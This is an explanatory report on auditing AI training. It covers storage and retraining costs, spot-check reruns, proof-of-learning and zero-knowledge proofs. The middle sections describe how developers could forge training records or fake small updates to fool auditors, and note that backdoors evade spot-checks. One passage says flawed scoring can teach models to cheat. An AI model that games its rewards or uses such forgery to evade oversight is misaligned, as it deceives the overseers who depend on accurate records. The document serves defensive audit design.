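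Most audits would work better with a combination of methods than with any one alone. Aggregate summaries can suggest where to look, and a few auditors can then read a random sample of de-identified chats in a supervised room. As with test questions, a few thousand chats are enough to put a useful upper bound on how often a failure occurs. Hurel and colleagues' principles for outside evaluators include collecting as little data as possible and setting time limits on access, and a small sample read in a supervised room satisfies both.

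### What it costs to keep the evidence

An auditor can't examine records that the developer has thrown away. Developers could plead the cost of storage, so it is worth working out.

Training a model commonly requires storing about 14 bytes for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up its weights): two for the parameter itself, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that the training method uses to calculate its next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full training state takes up about 14 terabytes, and 100 of them take up 1,400 terabytes. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, take up 60 terabytes, and a 5,000-word chat takes up about 30 kilobytes.

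The table assumes 2.1 cents per gigabyte a month for ordinary cloud storage and 0.1 cents for an archive that takes hours to retrieve files. Those are roughly Amazon's US list prices, and a large developer would probably pay less.

| Material | Size | Ordinary storage, per year | Archive, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of one finished model | 2 TB | $500 | $24 |
| One full training state | 14 TB | $3,500 | $170 |
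| 100 full training states | 1,400 TB | $353,000 | $16,800 |
| Training text, 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | $15,100 | $720 |
| 20 million chats | 0.6 TB | $150 | $7 |
| 50 billion chats | 1,500 TB | $378,000 | $18,000 |

If the model cost $50 million to train, storing all 100 states for a year would add 0.7 per cent to that cost in ordinary storage, or about 0.03 per cent in the archive. Even if storage prices tripled, this would be a small expense for any company that can train such a model, though it might be a burden for a university. Companies that train on images and video would pay more, because these take up much more space than text.

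Analyzing the records costs more than storing them. Having an AI model read 20 million chats of 5,000 words each means processing about 130 billion tokens. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, this costs $13,000, nearly 90 times the cost of storing the chats for a year. Copying data also takes time. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, one training state takes about three hours to copy and 100 take 13 days, so it makes sense for the auditor to work where the data already is.

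Cost is therefore a weak excuse for discarding training records. Developers discard them mostly because they are rarely required to keep them and because old records can hurt them in court. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. Neither rule requires developers to keep weights, training data or checkpoints, though saved checkpoints could help an auditor verify how a developer trained a model.

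### Retired models and deleted chats

Developers regularly withdraw old models, and then nobody outside the company can repeat an audit of them. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a code-writing model used in about 100 academic papers. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex available to them for a time.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. The promise doesn't include public access, but an auditor could ask the company to run an old model again. Running a trillion-parameter model for a week would take about 32 H100 chips and cost around $13,000, assuming $2.50 per chip per hour. The developer would also need to have kept the filters, hidden instructions and software the model ran with, or the auditor would be testing a system that customers never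 used.

AI companies have good reasons to delete chats. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, points out in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that protecting privacy includes not keeping data longer than necessary. An order to keep all chats, like the one in the Times case, puts every user at risk from a leak so that a few people can examine a small sample.

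According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps its logs in searchable form for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The plaintiffs say this left tens of billions of chats unsearchable, and that OpenAI destroyed nearly all the logs from its API. An auditor who arrives two months after a faulty update may therefore find few logs that are easy to use.

A narrower rule could require developers to draw a random sample of chats each month before routine deletion, remove identifying details and keep the sample for a year or two. Twelve monthly samples of 20 million chats would take up about 7 terabytes and cost about $1,800 a year in ordinary storage. Developers would still have to remove chats that users delete, and people may be especially likely to delete the ones that went badly. Developers could at least record how many chats they removed and from which month,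 so that an auditor would know how much was missing.

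## When does an audit need a model retrained, and what would that cost?

An auditor can use saved checkpoints and training data to learn how a developer trained a model. But to see directly how the model would have turned out with different training, someone has to train a second model with one thing changed and compare the two.

Most audits don't need a model retrained because they examine one that already exists. They might measure a bias, try to extract personal data, look for a dangerous ability or check that the tested version is the one on sale. Retraining matters when auditors want to know what caused a behaviour, or whether the same training would produce it again.

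### Questions that need a second training run

Suppose a chatbot can retell a novel, and the novelist wants to know whether that is because the developer trained it on her book. The direct test is to retrain the model without the book and see whether it can still retell the story. Finding the book in the training data isn't enough, because the data may also contain reviews and plot summaries that the model could have learned from.

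Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this test into a measurement. For a document x,

memorisation of x = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

where the score is how accurately a model predicts the document's words. They trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of a dataset, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. Nobody could afford to do that with a commercial chatbot.

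An auditor may also want to know how leaving a whole subject out of the training data affects a model. Questioning a model trained on all the data can't show this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some after removing documents that might help with biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and did about as well on other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material.

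Testing a claim about a safety method can also require retraining. A developer might report that a new training stage halved the rate of harmful advice between two versions of its chatbot. But the newer version probably also had fresher data and longer training, so the auditor needs a version that differs only in the new stage. If that stage comes last, the developer can start from a checkpoint saved just before it and repeat only the end of the process. Testing a method that applies from the start of training, such as filtering the training data, requires a whole new run.

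One extra training run may not be enough, because the same training procedure produces a slightly different model each time. A model starts from random numbers and usually receives its data in random order. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2022) released 25 versions of BERT, a small language model, that differ only in this randomness. Researchers can use them to check whether a result comes from the training procedure or from chance in a single run.

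If a safety score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the auditor has k runs with the method and k without it, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × 2 × √(2/k)

With one run of each kind, the margin is 5.5 points, so a single pair of runs can confirm a large effect but not a small one. Doing five runs of each kind reduces the margin to 2.5 points but means paying for ten runs instead of two.

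### How to estimate the cost of a run

The size of a training run is the number of FLOPs it takes, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. For a language model, a good approximation is

FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the parameters in use count.

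Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published its training figures. It dates from July 2024 and is far behind current models. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the run took

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

An H100 chip can do at most 989 trillion operations per second at the precision Meta used. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. Dividing the total number of operations by this rate gives about 27 million H100-hours.

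Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours, which implies a utilisation of 35 per cent. Breakdowns explain some of the unused capacity. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during one 54-day stretch of the training, or about one every three hours.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for mid-October 2026: $2.74 in an index of completed rentals and a median of $3.53 in advertised rates. At the lower price, the estimated 27 million hours would cost $73 million. The 31 million hours that Meta reported would cost $85 million at the lower price and $109 million at the advertised one. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index estimated the cost of the same model at about $170 million, or roughly $5.50 an hour. The choice of hourly price can therefore change the result more than the error in the FLOP formula does.

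Even the lowest of these figures would pay for more than 70 audits at AAL-2, the moderate level of assurance, if each cost $1 million. Repeating the run would also take three and a half years at a university with 1,000 H100s, which is a lot for a university.

### Estimates for newer models

The most expensive training run with a detailed public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch calculated the same cost from rental prices of around $2 an hour and from the chips' loss of value during the run plus electricity. Both methods use the same number of hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that number. Epoch derived it from xAI's statements about the previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how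 much larger the new run was. It describes xAI's statements as often vague.

Epoch AI also lists Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. To do that much in the estimated 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have needed to run at 57 per cent of their peak speed, compared with Meta's 35 per cent. xAI may have used less precise arithmetic, which H100s do twice as fast, or one of the estimates may be substantially wrong.

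Rental prices have also risen, and at $2.74 an hour the same 246 million hours would cost $674 million. Electricity makes much less difference. Epoch estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at the prices it assumes.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on Epoch's database, estimates Grok 4's training emissions at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide. Epoch's own estimate is about twice that, at roughly 154,000 tons. Stanford HAI also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their largest models, so outsiders have to guess the inputs to the cost formula.

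Estimates for 2026 models are harder to find. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, probably because the developers of stronger models released since then had disclosed too little for an estimate. The best guide is the trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, which reports that training compute is growing fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold. If costs kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, the most expensive run of mid-2026 would have cost about $1.7 billion, though this figure is an extrapolation and not an estimate for any actual model.

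### How earlier estimates have held up

Older figures show how much the costing method matters. In 2020 the cloud company Lambda estimated that training GPT-3 would cost $4.6 million at its rental prices. For GPT-4, released in 2023, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated about $40 million for chip depreciation and energy, while Stanford's AI Index estimated $78 million from rental prices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model had cost more than $100 million, without saying what that included.

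*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated the cost of training 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year and forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Costs have since risen somewhat faster than that, from $40 million for GPT-4 to $490 million for Grok 4 in 28 months, or about 2.9-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the inflation-adjusted increase in the record cost in Epoch's database since GPT-4 at roughly tenfold. The forecast therefore looks right or slightly cautious, but as of July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and no public estimate for a named model had confirmed a billion-dollar run.

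The cost of repeating an old training run falls as chips improve. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on its original 300 billion tokens would take about 221,000 H100-hours and cost $600,000 today. An auditor who is studying how a type of training works and doesn't need the newest model can save a lot of money by waiting.

### What the final run leaves out

Published costs usually cover only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 with a stated training cost of $5.6 million. This figure assumes 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, rented at $2 an hour. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the FLOP formula, that would take about 2.3 million H100-hours at 40 per cent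 utilisation, which is close to the reported number of hours.

DeepSeek's paper states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries. Many news reports nevertheless treated it as the cost of developing the model.

Experiments are the biggest omission. Developers run them to be sure that a method works before committing to a long and costly training run, according to Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the cost of their final runs.

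| Company | Spending on R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their IPO filings. The shares in the last column are much less certain because Denain and Wu had to estimate how much computing several models took. A single video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost MiniMax from $5 million to $51 million. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range as these three, its $5.6 million run would have been part of $25 million to $58 million in total computing spending.

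An auditor who repeats a known recipe can skip most of the experiments it took to find it. Denain and Wu similarly argue that competitors can copy a result for a fraction of the original cost once they know what works. But if the developer doesn't share the recipe, the auditor has to rediscover it.

Failed runs also add to the cost. Meta's published logbook for training OPT-175B, an open copy of GPT-3, records at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures. Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff, including employee equity, account for 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost of developing models such as GPT-4.

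Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, has become a much larger part of the cost of training. All the training DeepSeek-V3 received after the main stages took about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000. A month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a version that reasons through problems before answering, and later put the cost of the extra training for R1 at $294,000. xAI indicated that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 took about as much computing as the initial training on text.

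The FLOP formula works poorly for reinforcement learning. The model may write many long attempts at each task, using about two operations per parameter for every token, and then learn from only some of them. Outsiders rarely know how many attempts it made. Chips also run less efficiently when they generate text. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, their article gives 5 to 20 per cent in the main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. At 10 per cent utilisation, the same number of FLOPs costs four times as much as at 40 per cent.

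The case for testing a safety method by repeating only the last stages of training is weaker than it was in 2024, when those stages cost almost nothing compared with the rest. For a model trained like Grok 4, repeating them could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, unless the method being tested is applied after most of the reinforcement learning.

### What open projects have achieved

Some organisations have published everything needed to repeat their training. An early example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that more than 1,000 volunteer researchers built in 2022 on a French public supercomputer, with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. It was similar in size to GPT-3 but scored lower in Stanford's HELM comparison of language models. Alexandra Luccioni and colleagues found that the final training run used about 37 per cent of the project's computing electricity,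 and the rest went to other work.

Three more recent projects have come closer to commercial quality. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with its data, code and checkpoints. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, together with the country's national supercomputing centre, released Apertus in September 2025. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, trained its first large model with free use of Google's chips.

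The table applies the FLOP formula to one model from each project, at 40 per cent utilisation and $2.74 an hour. It also includes Llama 3.1 and the filtering experiment from *Deep Ignorance* for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | H100-hours | Cost to repeat the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One *Deep Ignorance* model | 6.9 billion | 0.55 trillion | 16,000 | $44,000 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 270,000 | $740,000 |
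| Marin 8B | 8 billion | 12.7 trillion | 430,000 | $1.2 million |
| OLMo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 740,000 | $2 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4.4 million | $12 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 27 million | $73 million |

Real costs are higher. The Allen Institute reports that OLMo 3 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s from start to finish, including the later training stages and time lost to problems. That is 1.4 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the figure in the table, and would cost $3.8 million at $2.74 an hour.

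On some tests, these models do well for their cost. Stanford HAI describes OLMo 3.1 Think, an improved version of the 32-billion-parameter model, as comparable to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with about one-ninetieth of the parameters. That description is generous, since Stanford HAI's own chart shows OLMo 3 scoring 78.1 per cent and Grok 4 scoring 92.7 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. OLMo 3's score is still impressive for a model trained with well under 1 per cent of the computing used for Grok 4.

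Apertus's developers left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their text, and changed the training method to make the model less likely to repeat passages word for word. An auditor can check whether those websites were left out by searching the published data. To measure how much the changed method reduced copying, the auditor would need to train another model without it, which could cost $12 million at full size but much less for a smaller model.

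Marin is the most useful precedent for an audit of training methods because it publishes a proposal with a stated hypothesis before running each experiment, and keeps the code and results online even if the experiment fails. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 14 of 19 tests. During a later run with 32 billion parameters, the team changed the model's design partway through because of sudden jumps in the error, so anyone repeating that run without the record of the change would have trained a different model.

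### Why money can't buy a copy of a closed model

An auditor with $85 million could train a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B but couldn't reproduce Llama itself, because Meta released the weights and a long technical report but not the training text. If the auditor used a different dataset, they couldn't tell whether a difference in behaviour came from the change under study or from the data.

Developers that keep their weights secret usually share even less. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted from 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only 4 with fully open code. Some training data isn't for sale to an auditor at a reasonable price. In May 2025, for example, the New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon for AI training, and an outsider repeating that training would need a licence too. Other data comes from users' conversations or from people the developer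 paid to rate answers.

To repeat reinforcement learning, an auditor also needs the original training environments. These are collections of tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, together with the software that lets the model attempt them and scores the result. A small error in the scoring can teach a model to cheat, so an auditor who wrote new environments might remove the cause of the behaviour under investigation.

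Extra computing power doesn't make up for missing methods either. Transformer notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspect that xAI lacked improvements its rivals had found.

Matching a model's score is much easier than reproducing the model. In January 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy spent about $73 training a model to perform as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. He estimated that GPT-2 originally cost $43,000 to train. But OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, and Karpathy used other text, so his result doesn't reveal why GPT-2 behaved as it did.

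For a closed model, usually only the developer can run a proper comparison, and it could often afford to. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the lower figure of $8.945 billion for the whole first half of the year. An $85 million run would take less than 1 per cent of the third-quarter spending, and a $490 million run about 5 per cent. The developer could fairly object to the larger run, since the chips could otherwise train or run a product.

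Training smaller models is the practical compromise. A developer could train two 7-billion-parameter models on its real data, one with the safety method and one without, for about $90,000 in total if each took as much computing as a *Deep Ignorance* model. The method's effect might be weaker or stronger at full size, so the auditor should ask for pairs at several sizes and check whether the effect changes steadily with size. The auditor should also fix the comparison in advance, as Marin does, and require the developer to report every run. Otherwise the developer could train five pairs and show only the best one.

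## Can an auditor check training without repeating it?

An auditor who doubts a developer's account of how it trained a model can rerun a few randomly chosen parts of the training, if the developer saved the right records. This costs far less than a full run. It can show whether the developer followed the stated recipe, but not how the model would have turned out with a different recipe.

### How a spot-check works

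Training consists of many small steps, and in each one the training program processes a batch of data and slightly adjusts the weights. Anyone who has the state before a step, the batch and the settings can calculate what the state after it should be. A spot-check uses this fact:

1. Before training, the developer and the auditor agree on the code, settings and data. The developer publishes a hash of each, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file.
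2. During training, the developer divides the run into segments, saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each one, and records which batches it used. The checkpoint has to include the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the dataset, because nobody can continue a run exactly from the weights alone.
3. The developer combines the hashes of all these records into a single hash and publishes it. Any later change to a record would no longer match.
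4. Only then does the auditor draw segments at random, ideally using a number from a public source that neither side could predict.
5. The developer hands over the records for those segments. The auditor checks them against the published hash, reruns each segment from its first checkpoint and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

The draw has to come after the commitment. Otherwise the developer could run the chosen segments honestly and fake the rest.

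Suppose a training run has 10,000 segments and the developer altered 5 per cent of them, perhaps by adding undisclosed data. An auditor who reruns 60 segments chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered segment (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This takes 0.6 per cent of the original computing, or $600,000 for a $100 million run. Rarer alterations cost much more to find because the auditor has to rerun more segments.

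| Altered segments, out of 10,000 | Segments to rerun for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost on a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | $600,000 |
| 100 | 294 | $2.9 million |
| 10 | 2,588 | $26 million |
| 1 | 9,500 | $95 million |

If the developer altered only one segment, 60 reruns have a 0.6 per cent chance of finding it. Checking later segments doesn't help, because the steps after a corrupted one can all be correct continuations of a corrupted model (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *ReplayAudit*). Spot-checks therefore work well for testing claims about most of a run, such as how much computing it used or whether the developer filtered out a whole subject. They are poor at finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, because a few data points can create one.

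The example also assumes that the developer kept a checkpoint for every segment. For a model with a trillion parameters, storing 10,000 full training states for a year would cost about $35 million in ordinary cloud storage or $1.7 million in an archive. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces this cost by making the random draw in stages. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the dataset), the developer publishes the hash, a random draw selects segments, and the developer deletes the rest. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so their developers would have to hold draws more often, perhaps weekly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead saves fewer checkpoints and recalculates the missing ones when an auditor needs them, which reduces storage but slows the audit.

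The auditor also needs suitable hardware. Each segment in the example costs an affordable $10,000 to rerun, but a trillion-parameter training state takes up about 14 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 175 H100 chips. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, suggest that the developer rerun the chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often, and that the auditor then pick a smaller piece of it. They could repeat this until the piece was small enough for the auditor to rerun, although a single step of a very large model may still need many chips.

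### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes over who owns a model. The real owner would have a log of the training, which a thief with only the finished weights would lack. They tested the idea on image classifiers with up to about 23 million parameters, and argued that faking a log would take at least as much computing as training the model.

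The main difficulty was that even an honest rerun doesn't exactly reproduce the original result. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding another 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips add them in different orders. The resulting tiny differences grow over many training steps. Jia and colleagues therefore accepted any rerun that ended close enough to the saved checkpoint.

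A cheat can sometimes exploit that tolerance. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues fabricated a series of checkpoints leading to a stolen model, keeping the difference in weights between consecutive checkpoints smaller than the permitted error. They then adjusted the training data so that a rerun would barely move the weights. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this worked only when checkpoints were many training steps apart and the tolerance was large, and the verifier can prevent both.

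But Fang and colleagues also developed attacks that took less computation and worked under a wider range of settings. One weakness was that the original method saved effort by checking only the largest updates in each epoch, on the assumption that faked updates would be large. A developer who knew this could include a few large, honest updates for the auditor to check and fake the smaller ones. Choosing segments at random after the developer has committed to its records fixes this, but the auditor must still tolerate some mismatch between the recorded and recomputed results. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a method secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

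### Checking which data went into a model

A developer that falsifies its training record is harder to catch than a model thief, because it has all the real records and plenty of computing power. It may also be willing to spend more on the false record than it spent on the training. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes a successful forgery as one that yields two valid records for the same model, one with a certain document in the training data and one without it. A company accused of training on a novel could then present the record without the novel.

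Choi and colleagues make it harder for a developer to misreport its training data by having it derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character in one document changes the order completely, so the developer can't easily build a false dataset that leads to the same model.

Choi and colleagues' other main test uses memorisation. A language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, but this improvement gradually fades. For each segment of training between checkpoints, the auditor takes 1 per cent of the reported data and checks whether the next checkpoint shows the improvement. If the developer invented the checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the improvement is missing or too small. Testing every segment this way takes about 1.3 per cent of the computing used for training, not counting any reruns. They tried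 the tests on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and on published models with up to 1 billion parameters, and the memorisation effect was clearer in larger models.

This test can't reveal undisclosed documents, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Rerunning a segment of the training can, if the auditor chooses the right segment. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code equal to 5 per cent of one segment's data, the rerun ended measurably far from the saved checkpoint. They say their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so it can't yet detect backdoors or copyright violations.

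It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data, so nobody can specify that data in advance. This gap is larger now than it was in 2023, since reinforcement learning may make up about half the training of a model like Grok 4.

### Making reruns match exactly

If honest reruns matched to the last digit, the auditor wouldn't need a tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The developer calculates at higher precision than the final model needs and rounds after each operation. When a number falls close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

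The results matched exactly for a 23-million-parameter image classifier trained from scratch and a fine-tuned 117-million-parameter GPT-2. For GPT-2, the rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual.

The auditor in this scheme repeats the whole training run, so the scheme saves money only for whoever settles a dispute. The auditor and the developer compare checkpoint hashes at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of the half where they first diverged, and so on. With 10,000 checkpoints, about 14 comparisons find the first segment on which they disagree, and a judge needs to rerun only that segment.

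*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed both scaling proof-of-learning and making it resistant to attack as unsolved problems. Two projects from 2026 have made progress on scale. In one of them, *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens so that anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps and get exactly the same result. The replay works on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The researchers published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

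The spacing of the checkpoints affects how much computation an audit needs. Sixty random steps make up 0.07 per cent of the run, but to check each one, an auditor has to replay about 50 steps on average from the preceding checkpoint. That comes to about 3,000 steps, or 3.7 per cent of the run. The auditor can check the extra steps too, by comparing each one with its published hash.

The developer bears most of the cost of exact replay. Training OPEN-1B took about five times as long as it would have with standard optimised software. Partly for that reason, the team used a tenth as much text as the Allen Institute used for OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo scored 31.9. A fivefold slowdown would add $400 million to the cost of a $100 million training run, hundreds of times the price of the 60 reruns.

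An auditor with the same type of chip and software as the developer can reproduce training results exactly with less computation. Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 13 to 50 per cent when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, and replayed 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

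They also ran a complete audit of a 100-step fine-tuning run in which they had planted three violations: a false error score, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed, and the eighth failed because the weights moved in the rerun but were recorded as unchanged. The auditor had to replay 34 steps to check those eight, and the audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Spot-checking therefore saves a much smaller share of the training time on a short run than on one with 10,000 segments.

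Xia and colleagues tried to speed up audits by taking most of the sample from steps with unusual error scores or weight changes. When the altered steps used four times the original learning rate (which controls the size of each update), audits were 49 to 67 per cent faster for the same chance of picking an altered step. When the altered steps skipped their updates, none of them looked unusual and the audit took 38 per cent longer. The researchers set the sample sizes knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A purely random sample is safer unless the auditor has good reason to expect a particular kind of cheating.

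| Work | Largest model | What the check involved |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues (2021) | About 23 million parameters | Reruns of selected updates, with a tolerance |
| Choi and colleagues (2023) | 1 billion | Memorisation tests; reruns on the 124-million-parameter model |
| Srivastava and colleagues (2024) | 117 million, fine-tuning | Exact repeat of the whole run |
| Donaghy and colleagues (2026) | 1.61 billion | Exact replay of any step on many kinds of hardware |
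| Xia and colleagues (2026) | 14 billion, fine-tuning | Exact replay on matching hardware; full audit at 7 billion |

None of these models is close to the size of the largest commercial ones, and no one has yet publicly tested exact replay on a run that used thousands of chips.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Reruns require the developer to show the auditor weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof of training would show that the developer followed a stated procedure on a dataset it had committed to, without revealing the data or the model. The proof would also cover every training step instead of a sample.

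Proofs of training are much harder to produce than proofs of a model's answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and the process often involves randomness. The proof also has to cover the calculation of weight adjustments, in addition to the model's output.

In the comparison of published systems in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest network with a proof of full training is an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Kaizen, the system that produced the proof, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step. At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B took would require more than two years, even for a model less than a hundredth of OPEN-1B's size. Srivastava and colleagues cite a longer time for Kaizen, 22 minutes per step. They needed 6 seconds, 1/220 of that time, to train a step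 of a similar network and audit it by replaying it.

*zkDL* (2023) reports a much faster time, under a second per step, for another network with 10 million parameters. The two times aren't directly comparable because the networks and batch sizes differ. Neither system has proved the training of a large language model.

Proofs of fine-tuning have reached larger models because LoRA changes so few weights. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied their method to Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, the largest demonstration so far. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step for its smaller LoRA setting. At that rate, a job of 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove, and a laptop could check the final proof in a fifth of a second. That is practical for a company that pays someone else to fine-tune a model, but the proof does not cover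 how the original developer trained the underlying model.

Liang and colleagues prove a model's test result instead of its training, which avoids the computation needed to prove training. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test data, and the developer proves the model's score. Based on measurements of the main operations, they estimate that proving would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. An auditor could use this to check a claimed improvement without seeing the weights, but the proof would not show what caused the improvement.

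The *Crypto x AI* survey also describes ZkAudit, which lets an auditor ask questions about a committed dataset without seeing it. For example, a novelist's lawyer could ask whether a book was in the data. ZkAudit first requires a proof that the model was trained on that dataset. The largest model in Liang and colleagues' figures for ZkAudit has 3.5 million parameters.

### Estimating what different training would have done

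Even a perfect proof of how a model was trained can't show whether a safety method worked or whether a chatbot learned to retell a story from one particular book. An auditor who can't afford a second full training run has three cheaper ways to investigate those questions.

One way to check training without repeating it is to train small models. In *DataDecide* (2025), Ian Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained models on 25 different collections of text and tested whether small models could predict which of two collections would produce the better large model. Rankings from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection for models with 1 billion parameters in about 80 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

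Accuracy of 80 per cent is useful for choosing between datasets, but it is weak evidence for an audit finding because one comparison in five was wrong. The figure also applies to only a sevenfold difference in model size. A model with a trillion parameters is about 140 times the size of one with 7 billion, and the smaller model may not show a dangerous ability at all.

An auditor can also restart training from a late checkpoint. If the developer introduced a safety method after that checkpoint, this gives the same comparison as retraining from scratch, and the only error is chance variation between runs.

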